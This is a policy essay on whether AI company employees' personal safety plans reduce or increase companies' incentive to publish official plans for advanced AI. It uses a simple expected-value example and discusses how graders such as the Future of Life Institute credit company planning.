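For safeguards that a company could build within a year or so, an insider's post is probably a fair guide to what people there are considering, though not to what they will do. A post about superhuman AI is best read as a proposal, whoever wrote it. After the next serious incident, companies will probably adopt some ideas from either kind of post but leave out the most expensive parts.

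### Do personal plans let companies off the hook?

An employee's good personal plan might make the company less likely to publish its own. Readers who want to know how Anthropic thinks about superintelligence can read Bowman, and recruits may find him reassuring. Graders may also count an employee's writing as the company's planning, as the Future of Life Institute did.

The earlier model of plan revision shows how this could happen. Suppose publishing a specific plan would bring the company a gain of 5, and the expected loss from having to revise it is 4. The company publishes the plan. But if an employee's post has already provided 2 of that 5, the official plan would add only 3, which is less than 4, so the company doesn't publish.

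But a personal plan can also increase the pressure on the employer. It shows that someone can write about the later stages in detail, which weakens the excuse that it's too early to say. Critics can also judge the employer against it. Hubinger's warnings drew press coverage and a response from Anthropic. Employees' writing also did not earn the companies good grades from the Future of Life Institute.

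A personal plan can also make an official one safer to publish, because readers find mistakes before the company commits to them. In the example, the expected loss of 4 could come from a 20 per cent chance of a revision that causes a loss of 20. If public criticism of the employee's post halves that chance, the expected loss falls to 2. The official plan is then worth publishing even though it adds a benefit of only 3.

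This should work best for measures that people can test now, such as monitoring and security. Criticism is less likely to settle how an untested method would perform on a superhuman system. The chance of a revision would therefore stay high, and an employee's post could still give the company less reason to publish. Since *The Checklist* appeared, Anthropic has published more about its near-term goals, but very little about the later stages. New laws and the redesign of its policy could also explain that pattern.

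Graders could remove most of the incentive for companies to hide behind their employees' plans by crediting each company only for measures it has adopted in its own name. Anthropic would then get credit for outside evaluators and automated red-teaming, but not for Bowman's ideas about what should happen after that.
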